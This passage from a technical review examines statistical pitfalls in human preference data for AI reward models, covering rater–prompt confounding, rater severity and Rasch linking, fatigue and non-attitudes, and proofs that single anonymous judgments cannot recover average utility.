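PRISM gives some idea of how unequal the shares are when people choose their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted who raised each topic. About 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did. However, 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be, so the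 split by demographic group was far from 90 to 10. The analysis did not cover expertise or a taste for long answers, which may correlate with topic more strongly than age or religion does.

### Unconfoundedness and overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse preference collection with the tools statisticians use for drug trials. The treatment is a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and the outcome is the rater's choice. They suppose that each rater has a potential choice L(x, y, y′) for every prompt and pair of responses, but the collector sees these choices only for the few comparisons the rater judged.

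When can the observed choices stand in for the potential ones? Unconfoundedness requires that raters' potential choices be statistically independent of the prompts and responses they receive. Overlap requires that every combination of prompt and responses have some chance of reaching every kind of rater. If C is a rater's kind (a group, a profession or a goal), overlap means

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ | C = c) < 1 for every x, y, y′ and c.

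Self-written prompts break unconfoundedness when C affects both the question and the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such detail more than other users do. If the dataset records C, an analyst can correct for this by comparing raters of the same kind or reweighting. In the coding example, giving the second group's 10% of judgments as much weight as the first group's 90% brings the figure back to 0.55.

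Reweighting requires both groups to have judged prompts of each kind, and this overlap is less likely when raters write their own prompts. If the first group had supplied all the coding judgments, the pooled figure would be 0.80, and the second group would have no coding judgments to reweight.

Overlap can't hold literally for text, since almost every prompt is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask only that each kind of rater judge every combination of the features that matter, such as topic, tone and length. Even this can fail for reasons unrelated to the raters, because good qualities tend to occur together. In one experiment, they built training sets in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, then tested reward models on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy fell from 64.5%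 with no correlation in the training set to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. Randomly allocating raters would not fix this, since the responses themselves have to vary more.

### The HH-RLHF experiment

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, known as HH-RLHF, has almost no overlap. Its helpful part contains requests for assistance, which raters judged for helpfulness, and its harmless part contains attempts to elicit bad behaviour, which raters judged for harmlessness. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels so that every pair of responses has a verdict on both criteria. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this extended version to control how closely a simulated rater's objective matched the type of prompt:

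ρ = P(prompt type matches the rater's objective).

The researchers made six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with ρ ranging from 0.5, where the objective is unrelated to the prompt type, to 1.0, where the data have the original pattern. They trained three reward models on each set. All three models took as input the same numerical representations of the text, produced by the language model Llama 3 8B, and the objective behind each judgment.

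The Base model took the objective as an additional input. The Multihead model converted the text into a shared internal representation, with a separate output for each objective. The Adversarial model added a network that was trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, while the representation was adjusted to make that prediction fail. This was meant to remove information about prompt type that has no bearing on quality.

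The table gives the percentage of test choices that each model predicted correctly. In mismatched cases, the objective and the prompt type differ.

| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
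| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

At ρ = 1.0, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. They did well on matched cases, so a developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would not have noticed the failure. Adversarial training did not help until a tenth of the training data was mismatched. At ρ = 0.8, the Adversarial model did better on mismatched cases than the Base model did with fully randomised data. A better architecture can apparently make up for limited overlap, but not for a complete lack of it. More overlap also lowered accuracy on matched cases, by two to three points between ρ = 1.0 and ρ = 0.5.

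These figures may not apply to ordinary preference data. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more sharply than most people's goals do, and the labels for the mismatched cases are synthetic. The models were also given each rater's objective, which no public voting site records. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this last problem and suggest asking raters to explain their choices briefly.

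### Harsh raters or poor responses?

Raters can agree about which responses are better and still give different scores, because some people mark everything lower. Psychometricians call this severity, and they usually estimate it with the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply the model to ratings of hate speech. In terms of response quality, it is

log( P(k) / P(k − 1) ) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

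P(k) is the chance that the rater gives a score of k, θ is the quality of the response, δ is the difficulty of the question put to the rater, α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the height of the step from score k − 1 to score k. Suppose a lenient rater is as likely to give a response a 4 as a 3. For a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the odds of a 4 over a 3 are about 1 to 2.7.

In the toy batch design, two groups of three raters judge three prompts each. Suppose the first batch averages 4.0 out of 5 and the second 3.0. The second batch could have poorer responses or harsher raters. Quality and severity enter the formula only as the difference θ − α, so lowering the quality of every response in the second batch by one unit has the same effect on the predicted scores as raising the severity of every rater by one unit. More judgments within each batch would not distinguish the two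 explanations.

An anchor prompt, which every rater judges, makes the two groups' scores comparable. Suppose all six raters also score the same response to a seventh prompt, and the first group gives it 4.2 on average and the second group 3.7. The second group then appears to be half a point harsher, and the remaining half point of the original gap would reflect a difference between the responses.

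One anchor is not enough for groups this small. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.9, the estimated half-point difference has a standard error of 0.9 × √(2/3), or about 0.73. Ten anchors would reduce it to 0.23. The anchors must also resemble the other prompts, because a group that is harsh only about code will score recipes normally.

Randomly assigning raters to batches helps even without anchors. The groups of raters then differ in average severity only by chance, so severity adds noise to the comparison instead of bias. An analyst can also use group anchoring, which means assuming after collection that the groups are equally severe on average. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tests this method for sparse ratings. The assumption is hard to defend if the groups chose their own prompts.

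### How strong does the link have to be?

Raters' severities are comparable across a whole dataset only if a chain of shared prompts connects every rater to every other. An easy way to guarantee this, given in *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions* (2018), is to include in each new judge's set at least one poster that an earlier judge has reviewed. If each judge reviews five posters, every judge after the first can add four new ones, so 25 judges can link 100 posters. By the same arithmetic, HelpSteer2 could have linked all its prompts with 306 raters judging 36 each, which is under a third of the raters it used.

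Leaving the links to chance is riskier. According to *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025), if each cell is filled independently with the same probability, a matrix with r rows and a similar number of columns will probably split into disconnected parts when that probability is below (log r)/r. For 1,000 raters and 1,000 prompts, the threshold is an average of about seven judgments per rater. Much of this risk comes from prompts that happen to receive no judgments, so a collector can avoid most of it by fixing the number of judgments per prompt.

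Real rating data can split into unconnected subsets. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyses 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for doctors. The full data were connected, as was each set of three examination rounds that the researchers tried, but the data from rounds 8 and 9 alone split into 19 subsets.

A connected design can still give imprecise comparisons between judges, because errors accumulate along the chain. If 25 judges form a line, each sharing one poster with the next, and each link has an independent standard error of half a point, the comparison between the first and last judges has a standard error of about 2.4 points. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* therefore recommends using at least two raters for each performance and changing the combinations of raters several times during an examination.

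*Determining the influence of different linking patterns* found that the number of anchors affected corrections for examiner severity. The anchors were four videos of students that all the medical examiners scored. The researchers compared corrections based on all four videos with corrections based on fewer. Using three videos barely changed the corrections. With two, the corrections correlated at 0.85 on average with the four-video corrections and depended on which videos were used.

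Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that estimates for the people being examined held up well when linking sets were small, while estimates for raters were more sensitive. This is encouraging for collectors who want to rank responses, but less so for those who want to identify harsh raters.

### Human and AI raters on one scale

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, so the models' severity now matters too. Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from general sentiment to calls for genocide. They asked nine language models the same questions about 70 of these comments, each of which had more than 200 human raters. To place the models on the human scale of severity, they used the 70 comments as anchors, fixing each comment's score and each question's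 difficulty at the values from the human data.

All nine models flagged comments as hateful more readily than the median person did, so they were less "severe", which here means less reluctant to call something hateful. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe and so closer to people (a correlation of 0.52).

Each model's severity varied with the order of the questions and the target of the comment. Reversing the order of the ten questions made most models less likely to flag comments, significantly so for four of them. For the most affected model, the odds of choosing the next more hateful category fell by almost half. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Subtracting one constant per rater would leave these differences in the data.

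Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, recommend checking connectivity and model fit before adjusting scores. They also point out that agreement statistics can miss severity, since raters who share a bias may agree closely.

### Which differences cancel in a choice?

Severity causes much less trouble when raters choose between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose rater j's score for response y is

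sⱼ(x, y) = r(x, y) − cⱼ(x),

where r is a value that all raters share and cⱼ is the rater's offset, which may vary with the prompt. The difference between the rater's scores for two responses is then

sⱼ(x, y) − sⱼ(x, y′) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′).

Asking raters to choose between responses instead of scoring them removes the offset between lenient and harsh raters. A lenient rater who would score two responses 4 and 3 and a harsh rater who would score them 2 and 1 prefer the same response by the same margin. In the batch design above, the harsh group would not bias the results if everyone made choices instead of giving scores.

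With scores, the offset remains whenever different people score the responses being compared, or when an analyst compares prompts, for example to find the topics on which a model performs badly. The analyst can estimate the offsets and subtract them, usually after shrinking them towards the average because each rater gives few judgments. If the same raters score both responses to a prompt, the offsets cancel, as they do when a rater chooses between the two, except where a score is at the top or bottom of the scale.

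Choices lose some of this protection when raters can also reject both responses. Harsh raters will reject both more often, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found this sort of shift on LM Arena, where "both are bad" verdicts rose.

Differences of taste do not cancel. Let tⱼ be the extra value that rater j places on brevity, and let b(y) be the brevity of response y. The difference in scores becomes

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + tⱼ × ( b(y) − b(y′) ).

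The last term disappears only if the responses are equally brief or the rater doesn't care about brevity. In the coding and essay example, every judgment was a choice between two responses to one prompt, and the pooled figures were still wrong by 0.20. Replacing scores with choices therefore removes the problem of harsh raters but still leaves raters confounded with prompts.

### Order and fatigue

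Judgments also depend on when a rater makes them, and showing prompts in random order limits the resulting bias. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, two people labelled passages in random order, some in a second batch on a different day. One labeller marked 5.6% of passages from 2026 papers as "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Because each batch mixed all kinds of passage, the increase affected them alike and did little harm to comparisons between them. If the second batch had contained only one kind of passage, the change would have made that kind look nearly twice as annoying.

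Two other studies from 2026 measured decline over time, though neither used preference data. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Two of the three people showed a clear upward trend, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their long runs became common.

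*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images, and then their accuracy fell sharply. The researchers picked this person and two others because their accuracy changed in distinctive ways, so the study shows that such drift happens but not how common it is.

An analyst can model drift if the dataset records the order in which each rater made their judgments. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) does this by numbering each rater's judgments in that order. Because a prompt may be tenth for one rater and first for another, the analyst can separate the effect of position from the effect of the prompt.

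### Answers without opinions

Raters normally have to answer even if they have no view. If a fifth of the judgments on a pair are random 50/50 choices and the remaining raters choose A with probability 0.8, A's observed share is 0.74, and the reward model will underestimate the gap between the two responses. The effect will differ between prompts if raters are less likely to have a view on some of them.

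Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM they found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 17% of paired ratings for prompts the researchers considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points.

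The cause of these measured inconsistencies is a matter of interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of 44 inconsistent PRISM cases with identical exchanges as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference. They based this largely on whether the content gave people anything to prefer. Carelessness could produce the same scores, although they report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

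They also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, so the filter may partly select for severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

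Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing such a response by d, the pooled probability rises by f × d. For example, if f = 0.20 and d = 0.15, a pooled probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.53. Adding more raters who work under the same conditions would not remove this bias.

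Both of those values are illustrative, and the size of any real effect is unknown. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators rather than people comparing AI responses. The most direct test would be to check whether a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material, but only AI companies and their vendors hold the records needed to do this.

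### What random allocation costs

People who write their own prompts know what they meant and what they already know, and they can often tell whether an answer solved their problem. A stranger has to guess at these things. Assigning prompts to raters at random therefore removes confounding but makes the ratings somewhat less valid, and the best evidence on how much validity is lost comes from neighbouring fields.

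Search engine researchers have long had to decide who should judge a document's relevance. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared task experts who had devised the search topic, task experts who had not, and people who were neither experts nor the topic's creators, and found low agreement. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new assessors re-judged every topic in a standard test collection. Agreement was again low, but the ranking of search systems stayed stable. So outsiders may be adequate for ranking systems over many prompts even when they are poor judges of a single prompt.

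That reassurance weakens as systems improve. When the same researchers scored the human assessors as if they were search systems, the assessors could no longer be meaningfully separated from the best real systems. Disagreement between judges was now as large as the differences the collection was supposed to detect. The same may well be true of comparisons between leading language models.

Outside raters do worse when the right answer depends on the person who wrote the prompt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that authors said their posts expressed with the emotions other people saw in them. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Choosing labellers from the author's demographic group raised the average F1 score only from 0.28 to 0.32, on an accuracy scale of 0 to 1. Matching raters to prompt writers by demographic group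 may therefore recover little of what the writer knows.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) comes closer to preference collection. Its human judges compared responses to ordinary prompts and to versions personalised for a particular user. They agreed with one another 94% of the time on the ordinary prompts and 40% on the personalised ones. The personalised sample was small, and the agreement rates had a standard deviation of 43 points. Responses to the personalised prompts were also often longer and had more constraints to check, so the judges' unfamiliarity with the user is only part of the explanation. The judges were all outsiders, so their agreement with one another doesn't measure how often they would have disagreed with the user.

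A collector could measure that directly with a design from search research. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease asked assessors for queries from their own recent searches, then compared the owners' judgments with those of other people. Preference collectors could keep letting raters write and judge their own prompts, and also send a random tenth of the prompts to other raters with the necessary language and expertise. This would provide some of the overlap that the HH-RLHF models lacked at ρ = 1.0. The second raters should also say whether they understood the request, because they may disagree with the owner either because their tastes differ or because they misunderstood it.

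## What can never be learned from one judgment per rater, however many raters there are?

Random allocation removes the confounding between raters and prompts, and adding raters reduces random error. But if each rater makes only one judgment, the data still show only how often people choose a response, and average utility also depends on how much they care.

### Two populations with the same single judgments

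Suppose 70% of people value response A one point more than response B, and the other 30% value B three points more than A. Average utility favours B, because A's average advantage over B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points.

Now ask a large random sample of these people to choose once each. If everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, people in the larger group choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and people in the smaller group with probability σ(−3) = 0.047. The overall share choosing A is

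0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526.

A reward model fitted to these judgments puts A ahead by ln(0.526 / 0.474), or 0.104 points. A population in which everybody values A 0.104 points more than B would produce the same data, and in that population A really is better on average. With a million raters, about 526,000 would prefer A in either case.

The example is adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which points out that the harm has no upper limit. The larger group alone gives A 51.2% of all judgments, so A wins however strongly the other 30% of raters dislike it.

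A second, independent judgment by the same rater on the same pair tells the two populations apart:

| Two judgments by one rater | Mixed population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Both for A | 37.5% | 27.7% |
| One for each | 30.2% | 49.9% |
| Both for B | 32.3% | 22.5% |

People with strong preferences tend to give the same answer when asked again, and people with weak preferences often switch. With only 100 raters, the share who switch has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a difference of 20 points would normally be obvious.

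### What pooled training estimates instead

Pooled training gives less weight to people who are sure of their choice. Aouad and colleagues prove this when utilities are linear in the response features and the differences in features are normally distributed. The fitted utilities are then proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, and each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing a given response. In the example above, the variance is 0.197 in the larger group and 0.045 in the smaller one.

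With more than two responses, pooled training ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, established this link. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative:

Borda(y) = average of P(y over y′), with y′ drawn as the dataset draws its alternatives.

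A win rate can't exceed 100%, so it understates extreme utilities. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a minority of low-income students badly want information about Pell Grants, and preference learning gives their wishes too little weight.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the collector shows, and average utility does not. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two groups of equal size:

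| Response | Value to group one | Value to group two | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility and narrowly beats response 1 head to head, winning 50.2% of judgments. But response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of judgments, compared with 52.0% for response 2. If responses 1 and 2 are sampled equally often, pooled training ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks response 1 first when response 3 makes up 4%, even with unlimited data.

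To see how often this could matter with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They estimated how much groups of respondents valued each answer option, then calculated Borda counts under different ways of sampling the options. Different sampling could change the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

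One Pew question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With options sampled equally, the Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although it was each political group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. The respondents never compared options in pairs, so these results depend on a model of how they would have chosen. The results show that the ranking is often fragile, but not how often rankings from real preference datasets are wrong.

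*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in Identity Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model directly on choices without a separate reward model. For some sets of preferences, the way the collector samples responses can place the one that beats all others anywhere in the ranking except last. When the pooled choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, sampling does not change the ranking.

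### Could a better method recover average utility?

No method can, in general, identify a population's best response from anonymous single judgments. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) by constructing a population whose judgments don't reveal its best response. A small minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at a tiny amount ε. The group sizes are balanced so that every pair of responses splits 50/50.

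Every judgment in this population looks like a coin toss. If the special response swapped places with any other, the data would look the same, so no method can find it better than by guessing. Yet its average utility is higher than that of the others by a factor of

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β measures how sharply choices follow utility. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99.3% of the time, and the special response is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other. With many responses to choose from, a guess almost always misses it.

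If the trained model may give any response, the loss is bounded, and the best response is worth at most the square of this factor times as much as the one pooled training picks, or 6.4 times as much at β = 5. But training usually keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the loss can then grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average, and it keeps the loss within the original factor in both settings.

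Shirali and colleagues show that the impossibility holds for any continuous relation between utility and choice, not just the logistic formula. With at least two responses and two types of rater, no method can learn the ranking by average utility without information about who made which judgment.

Having several judgments from each rater is not enough if the training method ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to data with two or more judgments per rater, for any method, including standard reward modelling, that gives little weight to a response that loses to all the others.

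A 50/50 split can also mean that nobody has a preference and the interface forced them to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would produce this split: one where everyone wavers, one where half firmly prefer one response and half the other, and one where nobody has a view. Repeated judgments from the same raters identify firm disagreement, and a "no preference" button identifies people without a view. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove that a collector needs both to separate all three cases.

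Their formula for the firm part is simple. If p is each rater's own chance of choosing A, then

(disagreement between two raters) − (disagreement between one rater's two answers) = 2 × Var(p).

In the mixed population above, two raters disagree 49.9% of the time and a rater's two answers differ 30.2% of the time, so Var(p) is about 0.098. In the uniform population, Var(p) is zero.

### How many repeated judgments are enough?

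A second judgment per rater distinguishes the two populations above, but it doesn't always show which option has the higher average utility. In a third population, half the people value A about 1.65 points more than B and the other half value B about 1.31 points more than A, so average utility favours A by 0.17. Yet 52.6% of single judgments go to A and 37.5% of raters choose A twice, just as in the mixed population, where B had the higher average utility. A third judgment would distinguish these two populations, because 27.4% of raters in the mixed population would choose A three times, compared with 30.0% in this one.

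Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how far this problem extends. They want to rank AI models by average utility, on a scale where each rater values each model's answer to a task between 0 and 1. Each sampled rater compares two models d times on one task. The argument has four steps:

1. If a rater chooses model A with probability p, a particular sequence of d judgments with w choices of A has probability p^w (1 − p)^(d − w). Multiplied out, this contains no power of p higher than p^d.
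2. Averaged over raters, the probability of any pattern of answers therefore depends only on the first d moments of p, meaning the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. With two judgments, for example, the chance of two choices of A is the average of p², and the chance of one choice of each is twice the average of p minus twice the average of p².
3. The average utility gap is the average of (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)). No finite sum of powers of p equals this logarithm, so two populations can share their first d moments and still have different utility gaps.
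4. The possible difference depends on how closely a polynomial of degree d can follow the logarithm. The worst error is at least proportional to tanh(β/4)^d / d, which shrinks exponentially as d grows.

Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. To rank the models reliably, the error in step 4 must be smaller than Δ, so the number of judgments needed per rater and task grows as log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that this many judgments are necessary and sufficient. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly fixed number of judgments per rater and task.

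That fixed number depends on how consistent people are, which β measures. At β = 1, tanh(β/4) is 0.24, so each extra judgment cuts the error by about 75%. At β = 5 it is 0.85, so each extra judgment cuts the error by only about 15%. Very consistent raters need more repeats because it takes many judgments to tell someone who chooses A 95% of the time from someone who chooses it 99%.

The estimators that reach this limit start from a series:

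log( p / (1 − p) ) = Σ ( p^k − (1 − p)^k ) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With d judgments, an analyst can estimate the first d terms without bias. One way is to count W, the number of times the rater chose A, and calculate (1/β) × (H(W) − H(d − W)), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. With β = 1, the formula gives 2.45 − 1.50 = 0.95 for a rater who chooses A six times out of eight, compared with the usual log-odds of ln 3, or 1.10. For a rater who chooses A all eight times, it gives 2.72, while the log-odds would be infinite.

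In the original 70/30 population, the estimator's error disappears slowly as raters give more judgments. The true value is −0.2, but the estimator averages +0.05 with one judgment per rater, +0.08 with three and +0.01 with seven. The average turns negative at eight judgments and then moves gradually towards the true value. An analyst who knew there were exactly two types of rater could manage with fewer judgments per rater.

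The randomised version of the method needs far fewer judgments on average than asking everyone eight times. Because p^k is the chance that a rater's first k judgments all favour A, a run of identical answers estimates that term directly. For each rater, the method draws a random number K, uses the first K judgments, and divides the kth term by the chance that K is at least k. This gives more weight to terms that are rarely reached, which keeps the estimate correct on average. Once a rater has chosen each model at least once, all later terms are zero, so there is no reason to keep asking.

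When Aiyer and Shao reduced Δ from 0.06 to 0.002 in simulations with five artificial models, the randomised method's average rose only from 1 to 2.24 judgments per rater and task, though its maximum per rater was higher. The number of judgments needed can grow as 1/Δ² under the obvious alternative, which is to estimate each rater's utility gap by maximum likelihood within the allowed range and average the results. When a rater's true gap is the largest possible, that estimate can be too low but never too high, and averaging over more raters does not remove the bias.

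They also built a more realistic test from LM Arena data. They sorted prompts into 30 clusters, fitted model scores within each, and simulated judgments from those scores. When the mix of tasks became harder, the three better methods still performed well, but the simple average got worse. Both tests drew every judgment independently from the formula that the estimators assume, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how human raters would behave.

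The number of raters must still grow roughly as 1/Δ², even with the best estimators. Repeats only ensure that the estimators converge on the right answer. LM Arena has plenty of raters, but each casts only a few votes, on their own prompts, so it has almost no repeats of this kind.

### Linking judgments on different prompts

A rater's identity can be useful without repeating a question. The method of Shirali and colleagues requires only pairs of judgments known to come from the same person, and the two judgments can be about different prompts, so it can be used on existing datasets with rater identifiers.

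They begin by approximating the share of people who choose one response over another. If δ is a person's utility difference, with mean m and variance V across people, then

share choosing the response ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V.

Standard training uses σ(m) alone, as if V were zero. The added term, which they call a first-order correction, allows for variation between people.

To estimate V, they train a model J to predict how likely one person is to choose particular responses in two comparisons. They then give J the same comparison twice. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that the person chooses the response both times, and J₂ the chance that they choose it the first time and not the second. Then

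V = ( J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² ) / σ′(m)².

J₁ + J₂ is the share choosing the response, so the numerator is the variance of people's choice probabilities, which is 0.098 in the 70/30 population. Dividing by σ′(m)² converts this into a variance of utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator, which minimise an average loss, cannot estimate V consistently from anonymous data. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but J has to be extrapolated from pairs of different comparisons to pairs of identical ones.

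One test of the correction used an artificial problem with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of rater, each with a different favourite. Average utility was highest at the favourites of two of the types. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, produced a compromise between them. With the correction, it correctly favoured the two favourites.

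In the 70/30 population, the correction would still wrongly favour response A over B. Putting J₁ = 0.375 and J₁ + J₂ = 0.526 into the formulas gives a corrected gap of about 0.17, which is further from the truth than the original 0.104. Two judgments can show how much people vary, but not that the variation is lopsided because a few people on one side care a great deal. The method may still be worth using where opinion is spread more evenly.

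### When every type of rater judges every pair

Shirali and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, in which one rater of every type judges every pair of responses. Average utility can then be learned exactly, using only the pairs on which all the raters agree. If the raters judge independently and rater i has utility difference δᵢ, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ).

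The exponent is the number of raters times their average utility difference. A panel of ten that matches the 70/30 population has seven raters from the larger group and three from the smaller one. Their utility differences sum to 7 × 1 − 3 × 3 = −2, so unanimous panels choose B about 7.4 times as often as A. But only about one panel in 10,000 would be unanimous.

One experiment tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, with new labels from three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. When one randomly chosen type labelled each pair anonymously, the reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. When all three types judged every pair, agreement rose to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%.

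The comparison favors the second method because the researchers redrew the three simulated judgments for each pair until they agreed. Doing this with human raters would be very expensive. Discarding pairs with disagreement is also hard to avoid. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and converges on the right answer must ignore those pairs. They suggest training a reward model for each type and averaging the results.

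### Do repeated judgments measure strength of preference?

These methods infer how much people care from how consistently they choose, and this inference can fail when raters remember their earlier answers. Suppose everyone values A 0.104 points more than B, as in the uniform population, but 39% of raters remember and repeat their first answer. Then 37.5% of raters choose A twice and 30.2% choose each option once. The 70/30 population, where B is better on average, produces the same figures. The model of Gölz and colleagues allows a rater's repeated answers to be perfectly correlated, in which case a repeat provides no information.

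A collector can reduce the problem by waiting a few days, putting other prompts in between and swapping the order of the responses. A collector who wants to compare AI models rather than individual responses can also generate new responses each time, although their quality will vary too. People don't always repeat their judgments, as the inconsistent scores in PRISM show. But if some of that inconsistency comes from carelessness or a lack of opinion, anyone using the formulas will mistake it for weak preference.

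The logistic formula is a strong assumption as well. A rater who values B ten points more than A but clicks at random on 2% of judgments will choose B about 99% of the time, which the formula converts into a difference of about 4.6 points. A few random clicks can make a very strong preference appear less than half its true size, and measuring strong preferences was the reason for asking twice.

If two raters care equally about a response but one reads more carefully, the careful rater will choose more consistently and so appear to care more. Aiyer and Shao avoid this problem by assuming that β is known and the same for everyone. Repeated judgments alone cannot test this assumption, because they identify only the product of β and the utility difference. A collector could check it by asking some raters directly how much the choice matters to them.

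### Assumptions that make single judgments sufficient

Single judgments can show which response has the higher average utility if opinion is spread symmetrically around its mean, as Aouad and colleagues prove. If responses A and B have the same average utility, symmetry means that people who lean towards A balance people who lean equally far towards B, so A's share of the judgments is 50%. Raising A's average utility relative to B's raises that share. A therefore wins more than half of the judgments exactly when its average utility is higher.

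Standard training can still go wrong under symmetry, because a single set of scores has to fit every choice frequency. Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator instead picks the scores whose predicted winner most often matches the rater's choice. It needs no rater identifiers and changes only the loss function.

A test of the sign estimator used 200 "digital twins", language-model personas based on long interviews with real people. GPT-4o-mini, playing each persona, judged 43,834 pairs of responses. Standard training ranked 12% of pairs differently from the personas' average utility, and the sign estimator ranked 8% differently, even though the personas' opinions had not been made symmetric. But the personas' chances of choosing a given response differed by only about ten percentage points on average, and real people may differ much more.

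The 70/30 population is not symmetric, because 70% of people are 1.2 points above the mean and 30% are 2.8 points below it. The sign estimator would choose A, as standard training does. Symmetry is least plausible, and a mistake matters most, when a response slightly pleases most people and seriously harms a few.

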